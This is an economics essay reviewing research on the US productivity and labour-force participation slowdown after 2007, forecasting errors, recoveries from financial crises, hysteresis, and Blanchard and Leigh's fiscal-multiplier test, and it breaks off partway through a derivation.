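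Potential output suggests a later date for the slowdown. Equitable Growth's *I Draw a Different Message from John Fernald’s Calculations than He Does* (2014) objects that Fernald's own series for potential output grew by 3.2% a year from 2003 to 2007 and by only 1.45% a year afterwards, which looks like a slowdown caused by the recession. The figures are still compatible with an earlier slowdown in TFP, because potential output also depends on labour and capital, which both slowed after 2007, and because an average that starts in 2003 includes the end of the productivity boom. But they leave room for the recession to have damaged labour supply. Fernald accepted that possibility in his slides *Comments on Bob Hall* (2016), where he answered "Maybe for hours" to the question of whether the cyclical had become structural.

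### What economists knew before the recession

Some economists warned of a slowdown before the recession, so what happened after 2010 could not have influenced them. Their warnings help test when the slowdown began and whether forecasters should have foreseen it.

Private forecasters had begun to lower their forecasts of productivity growth. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the median forecast for growth in output per hour over the next ten years was close to 2.5% until 2006. It fell by about a percentage point over the following decade, with about half of the decline between 2006 and early 2008. James Stock, a co-author of the paper, told the conference that the forecast was slightly below 2% in 2009. Output per hour in business then grew by about 1.1% a year. Since business produces about three-quarters of GDP, overestimating productivity growth by that much would raise a forecast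 of GDP growth by roughly 0.6 points a year, or nearly half of the policymakers' average error.

Fernald, Thipphavong and Trehan noted in *Will Fast Productivity Growth Persist?* (2007) that productivity growth had dropped from about 3% a year between late 1995 and mid-2004 to about 1.5% since. Prices of information technology were also falling more slowly than in the late 1990s, a sign that technical progress in that industry had slowed. But they thought a return to the low growth rates of the 1970s and 1980s was unlikely in the near term. Factories had taken almost half a century to get the full benefit of electric motors, and firms might still be learning to use computers. Productivity in nonfinancial corporations had also held up better than in business as a whole.

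In their 2018 summary, Hall and colleagues cite this letter as evidence that economists had recognised the underlying forces before the recession. That reading is generous, because the letter identified the slowdown but judged that it would probably not be so severe. It also warned that economists had a poor record of predicting productivity and that shifts in it usually went unrecognised for years. Tyler Cowen was blunter in December 2007, after a new model-based paper had concluded that the 1990s investment boom was unlikely to persist. In Marginal Revolution's *Is factor productivity due to revert to its long-run mean?* (2007), he summed up his own judgement as "who knows?"

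The warning about participation was much clearer. In *The Recent Decline in the Labor Force Participation Rate*, Aaronson, Fallick and colleagues (2006) divided men and women into 14 age groups each and estimated how participation in each group depended on age, year of birth, the business cycle and other influences such as education, marriage and life expectancy. This let them follow each generation as it aged. Women born in successive decades had been increasingly likely to work, but that rise had levelled off among younger women, and each generation of men was a little less likely to work than the last. The baby boomers, the large generation born after the Second World War, were also approaching retirement.

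| Projected participation rate | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson and colleagues | 66.1% | 64.4% | 62.5% |
| CBO | 66.5% | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| Social Security Administration | 66.3% | 66.3% | 65.2% |

The actual participation rate in September 2015 was 62.3%. Ageing accounted for about 2 percentage points of the projected fall. Fallick and Pingle also warned in *A Cohort-Based Model of Labor Force Participation* (December 2006) that ageing would put substantial downward pressure on participation.

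Fernald and colleagues list the CBO among those who saw the decline coming, but the CBO projected less than half the fall that Aaronson and colleagues expected. A forecaster who used the CBO's projection would have overestimated the 2015 labour force by about 4%. With a weight of 0.7 on labour, that would make the estimate of potential output almost 3% too high, or add about 0.3 percentage points a year to forecast growth over the decade. Forecasters could have avoided this error by using research that Federal Reserve economists had already published, but it is harder to say that they could have avoided the error in productivity.

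### Why participation fell

*Labor Force Participation* (Aaronson, Cajner and colleagues, 2014), the follow-up to the 2006 projection, cautions against concluding from the projection's accuracy that the recession made no difference, because such a severe recession makes the decline hard to interpret. The original model's projections for teenagers and older people were also uncertain. One reasonable change to its treatment of teenagers lowered the 2015 projection by more than a percentage point, and another raised it by half a point. The projection may have been accurate partly because errors cancelled out.

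The direct effect of ageing is easier to measure. Suppose 80% of adults under 55 and 40% of those over 55 are in the labour force, and the groups are equally large. The overall participation rate is 60%. If the older group grows to 55% of adults, the overall rate falls to 58% even though the rate within each group is unchanged. Aaronson and colleagues used this kind of calculation to attribute to ageing 1.3 points of the 2.8-point fall in the participation rate between late 2007 and mid-2014.

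Fernald and colleagues divided the population much more finely, into about 6,100 groups by age, sex, education, race and marital status. Education matters because better-educated people tend to retire later, and people now reaching their late fifties are better educated than earlier generations were. The changing make-up of the population accounted for 1.2 points of the 1.8-point fall from 2010 to 2016, but only about half of the fall measured from 2007.

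The rest of the fall in participation is harder to explain. Christopher Erceg and Andrew Levin compared American states and found that participation among people of prime working age had fallen most by 2012 in the states where unemployment in that group had risen most from 2007 to 2010. They concluded that weak demand explained all of the decline in this age group. Aaronson and colleagues replied that this result depended heavily on how the regression was set up and covered only a few years. Their own comparison of states, which used a longer history, still suggested that the business cycle might explain up to a third of the total fall, or about 0.9 percentage points. That would be enough to lower output by roughly 1% in 2014.

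By 2016 unemployment was close to normal, and Fernald and colleagues argue that little of the cyclical effect on labor force participation could have remained. Participation had kept falling while the job market improved. Unemployment had risen almost as much between 1979 and 1982 as it did in the 2009 recession, with no comparable drop in participation. Between 2004 and 2013, participation among people aged 25 to 54 fell in the richer half of families and rose in the poorer half, which would be surprising if a shortage of jobs were pushing the poorest workers out.

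Greg Mankiw doubted that the early 1980s were a fair comparison. Baby boomers were too young to retire then, but by the recent recession many were in their fifties or older and could retire if they lost their jobs. A recession could therefore have done lasting damage in 2009 even though an equally deep one did not in 1982. Stock agreed that the make-up of the labour force was different. This is probably the weakest part of the paper's case on participation, because a model based on earlier recessions can't show how a much older workforce would respond.

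### Weak demand and the measurement of TFP

Lucrezia Reichlin of London Business School raised a similar problem for productivity. The Okun's law method assumes that unemployment and output move together in much the same way in every recovery. In the 1990s unemployment was slow to fall as output grew, but after 2009 it recovered before output did. If the relation had changed, the method would predict that output would recover as fast as unemployment and would wrongly attribute the shortfall in output to trend and remainder.

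Reichlin then estimated the trends and a common cycle together from eight series, including output, hours, investment and TFP. In this model, the cyclical part of TFP recovered more slowly after 2009 than unemployment did, and it moved closely with investment. She also found that a change in demand affected TFP for longer than it affected unemployment. Weak demand may therefore explain some of the low TFP that Fernald and colleagues found. For example, firms that expect few customers may leave machines partly idle, which lowers measured TFP.

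Fernald had already answered part of this in his 2016 slides. He argued that Okun's law held much as it had in earlier recessions after allowing for low growth of potential output, and that the usual departures from it came from TFP. But he uses slow potential growth to defend Okun's law, while the paper uses Okun's law to show that potential growth was slow. Data on output and unemployment alone can't establish both claims, so evidence from before the recession and from the age structure of the population is more useful here than another regression.

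The smooth trend accounts for 1.18 points of the yearly shortfall of 1.81 points, leaving 0.63. Even if weak demand caused all of that remainder, it would explain only about a third of the shortfall, which limits Reichlin's criticism. Her model also shows the TFP trend turning down in about 2005, and she agreed that slower trends must explain at least part of the weak recovery.

Reichlin had given demand a larger role in October 2016, in conference slides on an earlier draft by Stock and Watson. She attributed the slow recovery of GDP mostly to government cuts and households paying off debt. She estimated a model on data up to 2007 and gave it the actual path of output after 2009. It predicted most other series well, but household saving was unusually high and debt payments unusually low. Fernald and colleagues rule out debt as a major factor because consumption was close to their forecast.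 This evidence is weaker than it looks because their forecast started from mid-2009, when households had already cut back. Reichlin also found that productivity growth had been declining since 2001 or 2002 and slowed further after 2010. This is consistent with an early start to the slowdown, but not with the view that nothing more happened after the recession.

Martin Baily, an economist at Brookings, thought the paper was right about TFP and participation but neglected the first years of recovery. Business output took nearly two and a half years from the trough to regain its old peak, compared with one year after the mid-1970s recession and half a year in the early 1980s. Firms didn't need productivity growth to get back to that level, and millions of people were looking for work. William Brainard of Yale added that unemployment had fallen at a normal speed on average, but slowly at first.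 By his calculation, the total time workers spent unemployed, beyond what a normal 5% rate would imply, was 30% greater than in the 1980s recovery.

Robert Hall replied that unemployment had followed a broadly similar path and that economists should measure the business cycle by unemployment, not output. He and his co-authors accept that weak demand delayed the recovery and that the lost output was very large. Baily is surely right about the level of output in 2010 and 2011. Baily also attributed forecasters' inaccuracy in this period to slow demand, but the record supports this claim less well. Federal Reserve policymakers' first forecast for 2010 was almost exactly right, and growth was at or above the factor model's path until the end of that year. The large errors began in 2011. Weak demand may have contributed to them, but by then unemployment was falling faster than most forecasters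 had expected.

### The missing test on other countries

Laurence Ball of Johns Hopkins University and Athanasios Orphanides, whose earlier work had shown how unreliable output gaps are, wanted to see the method applied to other countries. Recoveries in other rich countries were as slow as the American one, or slower. Most of those countries had not had an American-style productivity boom in the 1990s, so their productivity growth could not simply be returning to normal after one. Orphanides suggested that the slow recoveries might have a common cause, such as the credit crisis and the need to pay off debts afterwards. Ball doubted that an explanation based on American conditions would fit the evidence from other countries.

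The published replies don't answer this. Barro's comment explains part of the difficulty. From a quick look at the data, he thought the paper's use of unemployment would probably work for Britain, Canada and Australia, but not for Japan or several countries in western Europe, where average unemployment has shifted permanently. The objection is serious for the claim that the crisis had little to do with slow growth, but less so for the claim that American TFP slowed before the crisis, which could be true whatever happened in other countries.

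### Mismeasurement, regulation and computers

George Perry of Brookings questioned the official productivity figures. Statisticians have no good way to value new products, such as a smartphone that replaces a camera and a map. If they did, he suggested, the slowdown might disappear from the figures.

Measurement errors are large, but they can explain the slowdown only if they grew. Fernald and colleagues cite two studies from 2016, one by Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf and the other by Syverson, that found no evidence that errors in measuring technology had grown. A third, by Aghion and colleagues, found that missed growth had increased since the early 2000s, but by much less than productivity growth had fallen. A shift towards industries that are hard to measure, such as health care, doesn't explain the slowdown either, because productivity growth slowed in most industries.

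Mismeasurement explains the forecast errors even less well. Forecasters were predicting the official figures, and if those had always understated growth by half a point, the forecasts would already have reflected it. Poor data may account for a small part of the errors. Financial services and nonprofit organisations, both badly measured, contributed 0.10 points of the factor model's 0.57-point error. Total income, which should in principle grow as fast as GDP, grew by 2.34% a year from 2009 to 2016, while GDP grew by 2.06%.

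Barro suspected that government policy had slowed TFP growth. Fernald and colleagues had compared 42 industries using a count of words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations, and found no link between new restrictions and TFP growth. Barro and Steven Davis thought this count was a poor measure of what regulation does, and Davis pointed out that many rules apply to all industries. Barro preferred the World Bank's ease of doing business index, on which the United States fell from third place in 2006 to eighth in 2017. But he tentatively estimated that moving from eighth to first would add about 0.3 points to annual growth, so a drop of five places can't explain much of the 0.7-point fall in TFP growth.

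Fernald and colleagues favour the explanation that computers and the internet temporarily boosted productivity from about 1995 to 2004. Retailers, for example, could reorganise their supply chains around computers only once. The researchers reach this view largely by ruling out other explanations, and their industry figures support it only in part. After 2004, TFP growth fell by 1.3 percentage points in industries that use a lot of information technology and by 2.5 points in those that use little. Fernald and colleagues respond that all industries use information technology, which may be true but makes their explanation hard to test.

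### Evidence since 2016

More recent figures have not changed the estimated date of the slowdown, which the CBO still put at 2006 in its 2023 review. They make it less likely that the low figures from 2006 to 2016 were due to chance. They are less useful for answering Barro's objection, because they can't show whether growth would have recovered by itself without the recession.

Productivity has recently improved. Fernald and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no turnaround was in sight, though they allowed that artificial intelligence or cloud computing might one day bring another boom. By 2026 the Federal Reserve's chair was calling productivity growth strong. A lasting recovery would be a new break in the series, nearly two decades after the last one. It would not affect the case for a slowdown in 2006, but it would count against the 2017 forecast that slow growth would last for the foreseeable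 future.

Alan Krueger's *Where Have All the Workers Gone?* (2017) also attributes the decline in labour force participation since 2007 mainly to ageing and to trends that began before the recession. Participation among men of prime working age had been falling for decades, and about half of the men in this group who were outside the labour force may have had a serious health condition that kept them from working.

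Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, predicted at the 2017 conference that more prime-age workers would return to the labour force. The overall participation rate rose slightly, from 62.3% in September 2015 to about 63% in 2019, even though the population was still ageing. Some of the earlier decline must therefore have been reversible, and Fernald and colleagues concluded too early that the cyclical part had gone by mid-2016. But the rate remained well below its 2007 level of 66%.

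## Recoveries from other financial crises and the question of lasting damage

Recoveries after 2009 were slow even in countries that had never had an American-style productivity boom, so Orphanides suspected that the credit crisis was a common cause. By then, economists had studied many earlier crises, mostly outside the United States, and found that output rarely returned to its earlier path. A forecaster who relied on that record instead of American recoveries since 1945 would have predicted slower growth and been more accurate. It is harder to show that the crises caused the subsequent losses in output.

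### The record of earlier crises

Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, studied financial and political crises in 190 countries, rich and poor. They estimated a model of output growth and used it to work out how output responds to a crisis, as *Recovery from Economic Disasters* describes. If a crisis lowers growth by 4 percentage points in its first year and 2 in its second, output ends up about 6% lower than it would have been, and stays there unless growth later runs above normal. They found no significant rebound after financial crises.

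*The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018), published ten years after their 2008 paper, puts the average lasting loss at 10% for banking crises and 5% for balance of payments crises, in which a country runs short of foreign currency. When the two struck together, the loss was 15%. Other economists cite the 2008 paper for a loss of 7.5% over ten years.

A model of growth rates can miss a rebound spread over many years, as the unit root tests could. *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?* criticises the 2008 estimates for being sensitive to the form of the model in this way. Its own more direct estimates, for 99 countries from 1974 to 2001, still give a loss of around 10% for an average banking crisis.

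Forecasters could have known about this research. A reader sent the 2008 paper to Greg Mankiw during his quarrel with Krugman, and Mankiw posted its abstract on 4 March in *The Myth of Economic Recovery* (2009). Two years later the CBO still expected the crisis and the recession to lower potential output by only about 2%. Taking 10% off the CBO's 2008 projection for the third quarter of 2016 would have given 115.7 on the Economic Policy Institute's index, compared with actual output of 114.0.

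Some of that accuracy is luck. In 2014 the CBO attributed about two-thirds of its cuts to having overestimated trends before the recession, which means much of the 10% would have offset a different mistake. But Cerra and Saxena found that people tend to be too optimistic about growth before a financial crisis, so perhaps the two mistakes often occur together.

They advised forecasting more cautiously after recessions. If the Federal Reserve's policymakers had predicted their own longer-run growth rate of 2.7% for every year from 2010 to 2016, with no rebound, their forecasts would have been too high by about half a percentage point on average instead of 1.3 points.

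Reinhart and Rogoff (2014), in *Recovery from Financial Crises*, looked at fewer countries over a longer period. They collected 100 systemic banking crises (episodes with bank runs or failures, heavy loan losses and large government rescues) from 1857 onwards. For each one, they recorded how far output per person fell and how many years it took to regain its previous peak.

| | Fall in output per person | Years from peak to trough | Years from peak to recovery |
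|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies, mean of 63 crises | 9.6% | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| Advanced economies, median | 7.1% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Emerging markets, mean of 37 crises | 14.8% | 3.7 | 10.0 |
| United States after 2007 | about 5% | 2 | 6 |

In 45% of the episodes, output fell again before regaining its previous peak. Of the twelve countries that had a systemic crisis in 2007 or 2008, only Germany and the United States had regained their previous peak by 2013. Reinhart and Rogoff had already argued in *This Time is Different, Again?* (2012) that the slow American recovery should not have surprised anyone, given their 2009 work.

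The medians are a better guide than the means, because some of the longest recoveries had little to do with banks. Spain's recovery took 26 years from 1931, a period that included its civil war. Output in the Netherlands took 21 years to recover from a crisis dated to 1939. The study also includes no ordinary recessions, so it can't show how much a crisis lengthens a recovery.

### Credit booms and what follows them

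In *When Credit Bites Back*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2013) compared financial recessions with other recessions. They identified 223 recessions in 14 advanced countries between 1870 and 2008, excluding those around the two world wars, and classified 50 as financial because they coincided with a systemic banking crisis. The table shows average output per person relative to its level in the peak year.

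| Years after the peak | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 normal recessions | −2.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| 50 financial recessions | −2.7% | −3.1% | −2.5% | −0.9% | 1.0% |

The two kinds of recession look similar for the first year. By the fifth year the gap is 3.5 points, or 6 points after adjusting for differences in starting conditions, including inflation, interest rates, investment and earlier lending.

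Jordà and colleagues then asked whether recessions were worse after heavier borrowing. For each expansion, they measured excess credit, which is how fast bank loans had grown relative to GDP, compared with the historical average. One standard deviation more excess credit was followed by output about 1% lower, on average over the next five years, after a normal recession and about 2% lower after a financial one. They do not claim that the extra credit caused the lower output. Lenders may be most generous when people are too optimistic, and the disappointment would then hurt growth even without the debt.

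They made two predictions for the United States from 2007 onwards. The first was based only on bank loans, which had grown by 1.74 percentage points of GDP a year from 2001 to 2007. The second also included lending outside the banks, such as mortgages that lenders had bundled and sold to investors, which raised the growth rate to 5.0 points a year. Output per person to 2012 roughly followed the first prediction and stayed above the second. The American recovery was therefore ordinary or even rather good by the standard of earlier crises.

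### How debt slows spending

If house prices fall by a quarter, a family with a $160,000 mortgage on a $200,000 house will owe $10,000 more than the house is worth. The family can't move without finding that money, and few lenders will refinance the loan at a lower rate. It will probably cut its spending and pay off debt. Other people's incomes fall as a result, and those with mortgages may then cut their spending too.

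Banks are in trouble at the same time. A bank that holds $5 of capital for every $100 of loans, and loses $2 on bad mortgages, has $3 left. At the old ratio, that supports only $60 of loans. Unless the bank can raise new capital, it has to turn away borrowers, including sound firms that had nothing to do with housing. If inflation also drops, debts fixed in dollars are larger relative to incomes than borrowers expected.

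In the financial recessions that Jordà and colleagues studied, investment per person fell by about 20% on average and was still depressed five years later, compared with a fall of about 5% in normal recessions. In financial recessions that followed a credit boom, lending per person on average did not grow for five years and prices hardly rose. They also point out that Britain, Spain and Ireland, which had large credit booms before 2008, recovered more slowly than Germany and Switzerland, and they cite work by Mian and Sufi finding a similar pattern among American counties.

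Like any other explanation based on demand, though, debt fits badly with the fast fall in American unemployment. It can explain much of the forecast error for 2009 and 2010, but to explain the error for 2014 it would also have to lower productivity or push people out of the labour force.

### Measuring from the peak or from the trough

A country that loses 2% of its output in one year and then grows by 2% a year is back at its peak level about two years after the downturn began. A country that loses 10% over three years and then grows by 3% a year needs more than six. The second country takes about three times as long to regain its peak, even though it grows faster once output starts rising. Much of the disagreement about financial crises comes from whether recovery is measured by the time taken to regain the peak or by the growth rate after the low point.

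Forecasters in the summer of 2009 were already near the trough and needed to know how fast output grows from there. The table below gives rough estimates based on the two historical studies. The estimate from Jordà and colleagues covers the three years after the low point of the average path, and the one from Reinhart and Rogoff covers the time between trough and recovery. The last column adds 0.8 points for American population growth.

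| Record used | Growth in output per person | Implied growth of American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Jordà and colleagues, normal recessions | 1.8% a year | 2.6% |
| Jordà and colleagues, financial recessions | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Reinhart and Rogoff, advanced economies, medians | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Reinhart and Rogoff, advanced economies, means | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| United States, 2009 to 2013 | 1.3% | 2.1% |

The first two rows are probably a little low, because the recessions reached bottom in different years and averaging them flattens the rebound. But every row is far below the 4% or so that the policymakers first predicted for each year from 2011 to 2013. Forecasts based on these past recoveries would have reduced that error by at least half.

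Even a forecaster who ignored the banking crisis would have predicted growth of only 2.6% from the ordinary recessions in this international sample. People were misled mostly because they used the post-war United States as the standard. The American recovery was slower than nearly all of these averages when measured from the trough. It compares well with other crises when measured from the peak because the fall was shallow by the standards of financial crises, so a small rise was enough to return to the peak.

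### Evidence for fast recoveries

*Deep Recessions, Fast Recoveries, and Financial Crises* (Bordo and Haubrich, 2012) reached a different conclusion using only American data. It examined 27 business cycles since 1882 and measured each recovery from its trough, first over four quarters and then over a period as long as the preceding contraction. On the longer measure, deep recessions with a financial crisis had especially strong recoveries. Each extra percentage point of lost output was associated with more than 1.5 points of extra growth. Mild recessions with a crisis had slower recoveries than usual. The threshold between mild and deep was a fall in output of about 3.25%.

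By Bordo and Haubrich's measure, American output fell by more than 5% in the recession that began in 2007. The rule that deeper recessions are followed by stronger recoveries would therefore have led a forecaster in 2009 to predict an unusually strong one. Bordo and Haubrich list this recovery as one of three exceptions to the rule, with those of the 1930s and the early 1990s. They suspect that the collapse of house-building explains a sizeable part of the shortfall.

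Bordo and Haubrich's result depends a good deal on which cases count. They treat nine recessions as financial, including those of 1973 and 1981, when the banking trouble was minor. By Reinhart and Rogoff's count, only four of the 27 cycles had no financial crisis, which would leave almost nothing to compare with. Bordo and Haubrich also drop the recession of 1945, which was the deepest of the century outside the Great Depression and had a very weak recovery, and they admit that this matters. The difference between crisis and other recoveries remains when they exclude the Great Depression, but it disappears in the cycles since the Second World War and when they look at only the first four quarters.

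Jordà and colleagues object that one country has too few recessions to settle the matter. That seems right, and three exceptions out of nine is a lot when they include the recoveries from the Great Depression and the 2009 recession. But the study does show that a fast recovery can follow a banking crisis, as it did in the United States after 1907 and 1982.

Christina Romer, who had chaired the Council of Economic Advisers when it published its 2009 forecast, reached a similar conclusion about rich countries in general in a study with David Romer. They found that output losses after financial crises varied greatly, were moderate on average and often didn't last. The study, whose abstract Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read* reprints, covers 24 OECD countries from 1967 to 2007. The Romers judged the health of each financial system from reports written at the time. This guards against hindsight,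 since a historian who knows that output collapsed may be quicker to call the earlier banking trouble a systemic crisis.

Equitable Growth's *Are recoveries from financial crises always slow?* reports that a moderate crisis lowered output by about 3% to 4%, and that the average recovery was slow only because of Japan. Norway had a severe crisis in the early 1990s with hardly any effect on output. Part of the variation comes from how bad the financial distress became and how long it lasted. Forecasters in 2009 could see that American distress was severe, but they could not yet know its peak or duration, so this evidence supports a wide range of forecasts more than a forecast of a quick rebound.

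The United States also seems to have recovered more completely than other countries. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, a survey by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena (2023), reports a comparison based on variance ratios. If every shock to output is permanent, uncertainty about its level keeps growing and the ratio is 1. If output always returns to a fixed trend, the ratio falls towards zero over long periods. John Cochrane estimated a ratio of about one-third for the United States. Timothy Cogley applied the method to nine OECD countries for 1871 to 1985 and found an average of 1.16 outside the United States.

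Forecasters in 2009 had to decide whether the United States would recover as it usually had or as countries do after a banking crisis. Reinhart and Rogoff argued for the second because American crises before 1945 had also been long and deep. After nine of those crises, output per person took an average of 6.7 years to regain its peak. Reinhart and Rogoff were closer to right about this recovery, but the data available in 2009 did not make the choice obvious.

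### Whether recessions lower potential output

Hysteresis, the idea that recessions themselves do lasting damage to the economy, is one explanation for what usually happens after a crisis. If it is correct, forecasters should lower their projected path for output after any deep recession, regardless of how productivity was growing beforehand.

In 2014, Laurence Ball measured the damage in 23 countries by comparing the path of potential output expected in 2007 with newer estimates from the OECD and the IMF. According to Cerra and colleagues, the average loss, weighted by economy size, was 8.4%. Estimated potential output had fallen almost one-for-one with actual output. In the worst-hit countries, the growth rate of potential output had also dropped, so the loss was still growing.

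Ball's method counts any earlier slowdown as damage from the recession. If potential growth had fallen unnoticed from 2.5% to 1.8% a year shortly before 2007, the path drawn in 2007 would have been nearly 5% too high by 2014 even without a recession, and the method would have counted that gap as a loss caused by the recession. Something like this happened in the United States, as the CBO's account of its cuts shows.

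A second problem, as Coibion and colleagues showed, is that official estimates of potential output drift towards actual output whatever caused it to fall. The estimates could therefore have fallen almost one-for-one with actual output without any hysteresis. Cerra and Saxena, who do believe in lasting losses, also argue that potential output was revised down to meet actual output. They add that the revisions made most rich countries appear to have been overheating in 2007, though there was no sign of it at the time.

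The best defence of Ball's conclusion is that losses differed between countries. Cerra and colleagues say that the largest losses followed the worst crises, and regard this as support for hysteresis. There would be no particular reason for that pattern if every country had merely been growing more slowly than people thought. But Chen, Mrkaic and Nabar (2019), in *The Global Economic Recovery 10 Years After the 2008 Financial Crisis*, found persistent losses whether or not a country had suffered a banking crisis in 2007–08, with weak investment as an important channel. That could mean that deep recessions of any kind leave damage, or that growth was slowing in many places for other reasons.

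### Recessions with different causes

One way around the problem is to look at recessions that clearly began with a fall in demand. Olivier Blanchard, Eugenio Cerutti and Lawrence Summers (2015) studied 122 recessions in 23 advanced economies and found that output stayed below its previous trend after about 70% of them. Some of these recessions happened because a central bank raised interest rates to bring inflation down, which should have no direct effect on technology or the size of the workforce. About 63% of the recessions in this smaller group were followed by lasting losses, according to an earlier version of *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* (Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, 2020).

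The argument for hysteresis rests mainly on the similarity of the two shares, which suggests that recessions that began with weak demand leave nearly as much damage as the rest. This evidence is less decisive because a general slowdown in growth would also produce similar shares. Growth in most rich countries slowed over the decades after the early 1970s, so a trend line drawn before almost any recession in that period would end up too high, whatever had caused the recession.

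In 2020, Òscar Jordà, Sanjay Singh and Alan Taylor studied the lasting effects of interest rate rises. A country with a fixed exchange rate and free movement of capital has to follow the interest rates of the country it is tied to, so its rates can rise for reasons unrelated to conditions at home. Using 125 years of data for 17 countries, they found that a one-percentage-point rise left output about 6% lower after twelve years. For the period since the Second World War, the figure was about 2.5%. Both capital and TFP grew more slowly.

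This result is hard to reconcile with the view of Coibion and colleagues that the effects of such shocks fade. They considered it an error that official estimates of potential output drifted down after interest rates rose. If the new result is right, the estimates may have moved in the right direction, even if only by accident. An effect that lasts twelve years may not be permanent, but it lasts longer than any forecast discussed here, so a forecaster would not need to know what happens after that.

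### How the damage might happen

The most obvious way a recession can do lasting damage is through its effect on workers. People who lose their jobs may lose skills, and employers may take a long gap in work as a bad sign. Danny Yagan compared places within the United States and found that for each extra percentage point that local unemployment rose between 2007 and 2009, the local working-age employment rate ended up more than 0.3 points lower. A nationwide slowdown can't explain that difference, because it would have reduced employment in hard-hit and lightly hit places alike.

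National unemployment rose by about 4.5 points during the recession. If Yagan's figure applied to the whole country, the employment rate would have fallen by about 1.4 points and output by between 1% and 2%. That would be a meaningful part of the shortfall, but not all of it. Comparing places also can't show how much employment the country lost, since some jobs may have moved from one place to another.

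Anzoategui, Comin, Gertler and Martinez described in 2019 how weak demand could slow productivity growth by delaying the adoption of new technology. A new machine or piece of software raises a firm's productivity only after the firm has paid to install it and trained people to use it. If a firm expects the change to cost $1 million and save $2 on every unit it sells, it needs to sell 500,000 units to recover the cost. In a slump it may expect to sell only 400,000, so it waits. While many firms wait, TFP grows more slowly even though the technology is available, and output stays below its old path unless adoption is later faster than normal.

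Weak lenders can also cause lasting damage. Romain Duval, Gee Hee Hong and Yannick Timmer compared firms in many countries that had weaker or stronger finances before 2008. Afterwards, the weaker firms had a lasting fall in total factor productivity growth, cut spending on things like research and software more than the stronger firms did, and applied for fewer patents. The difference accounts for about a third of the slowdown in productivity within firms. This is good evidence that the crisis itself did some harm.

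Slow adoption may be one reason US productivity growth stayed low after 2009, when the CBO expected it to recover. But most of the slowdown in TFP came before the recession, so slow adoption can't explain why productivity growth was already low in 2006.

More recent work suggests that recessions do lasting damage through employment rather than technology. In *Estimating Hysteresis Effects*, Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues (2025) looked for American demand shocks that may have permanent effects on output, and found that these shocks have been important, especially since the 1980s. The recessions they cause permanently lower employment and investment but hardly change output per worker. The damage occurs through long-term unemployment and lower labour force participation, mostly among the least productive workers.

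If hysteresis works that way in the United States, it can explain some of the fall in participation after 2009 but very little of the weak productivity. Ageing caused a large share of the fall in participation, so only a modest part is left for hysteresis to explain.

Cerra and colleagues would give hysteresis a larger role. They accept that the American recovery is consistent with both hysteresis and a slowdown in TFP that began earlier, and that one episode isn't enough to distinguish between them. But they think a break in productivity can't be the whole explanation, because other rich countries had such similar experiences and policy had such lasting effects. They also find it implausible that technology happened to get worse just when the banks failed. This last argument is weaker if the slowdown came first, because the two events didn't coincide.

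### The recovery after the pandemic

When the 2020 recession began, the historical record again suggested lasting losses. Chang Ma, John Rogers and Sili Zhou studied six earlier epidemics and found that output was still below its old level five years later, with effects as large as those of a systemic banking crisis. Cerra and colleagues cited the study in May 2020 as a reason to worry.

In the United States this turned out to be much too gloomy. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, output was about 12% higher at the end of 2024 than at the end of 2019. That is about 2.3% a year, more than the 1.9% the policymakers had considered normal in 2016. By this measure the economy had more than made up its lost ground in five years. In 2012, output was only 3.7% higher than at its peak five years earlier, before the financial crisis.

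A deep recession, then, does not always lower the path of output permanently, so the claim that recessions of all types do so is too strong. But the two recessions differed in nearly every other way. The 2020 recession lasted two months and was not followed by a wave of bank failures, and the government sent households so much money that many ended up with less debt. People who believe in hysteresis can argue that fast, generous policy prevented lasting damage this time. Those who blame the earlier slowdown can reply that forecasters had a realistic trend in 2020 and an outdated one in 2009. They can add that even the recovery after 2020 would have fallen short of the old 2.7% trend, at which output would have had to grow by 14% in five years.

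## Cross-country regressions of forecast errors on austerity and other causes

In 2010 many European governments planned austerity, meaning spending cuts and tax increases to reduce their budget deficits, although their economies were still weak. Growth then fell far short of forecasts in some countries and beat them in others. Austerity plans also differed widely, so economists could compare them with the forecast errors. They found that in 2010 and 2011 the largest shortfalls in growth came where governments had planned the most austerity. This helps to explain why forecasts failed worse in some European countries than in others, but it explains much less about errors that forecasters made everywhere.

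### The test

The fiscal multiplier is the change in output caused by a one-unit change in government spending or taxes. If a government cuts its spending by €1 billion and output falls by €500 million, the multiplier is 0.5.

A forecaster who knows that a government plans to cut its deficit will already have lowered the growth forecast to allow for it. If the allowance is about right, countries with large planned cuts should be no more likely to disappoint than countries with small ones. If it is too small, growth should fall short by more where the planned cuts are larger. Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, tested this at the IMF. Their equation was:

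forecast error = α + β × planned deficit cut + e

The forecast error is actual growth over two years minus forecast growth, so a negative error means that growth was lower than forecast. (The CBO uses the opposite sign.) The planned deficit cut is the change that the IMF expected in the government's structural balance over the same two years, as a percentage of potential output. The structural balance is the budget balance without the effects of the business cycle and one-off items. The constant α is the average error for countries that planned no change, and e is the part of the error that the equation doesn't explain. If forecasters judged the effect of deficit cuts correctly, β should be zero.

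Blanchard and Leigh used the IMF's April 2010 forecasts of growth in 2010 and 2011 for 26 European economies (23 members of the European Union plus Iceland, Norway and Switzerland). Their estimate of β was −1.095 (standard error 0.255), so each extra 1% of GDP in planned cuts went with about 1.1 percentage points less growth than forecast. Planned cuts accounted for half of the variation in forecast errors between countries.

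The estimate of α was 0.775, so a country that planned no cuts would have been expected to grow about 0.8 percentage points more than forecast over the two years, and one that planned cuts of 3% of GDP 2.5 points less.

### Why the multiplier was not 1.1

The coefficient measures how far the actual multiplier exceeded the one built into the forecasts. Let g be growth over two years without any cuts, F the planned cut, k the multiplier that the forecaster assumed and m the true one:

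forecast growth = g − k × F

actual growth = g − m × F

forecast error = −(m − k) × F

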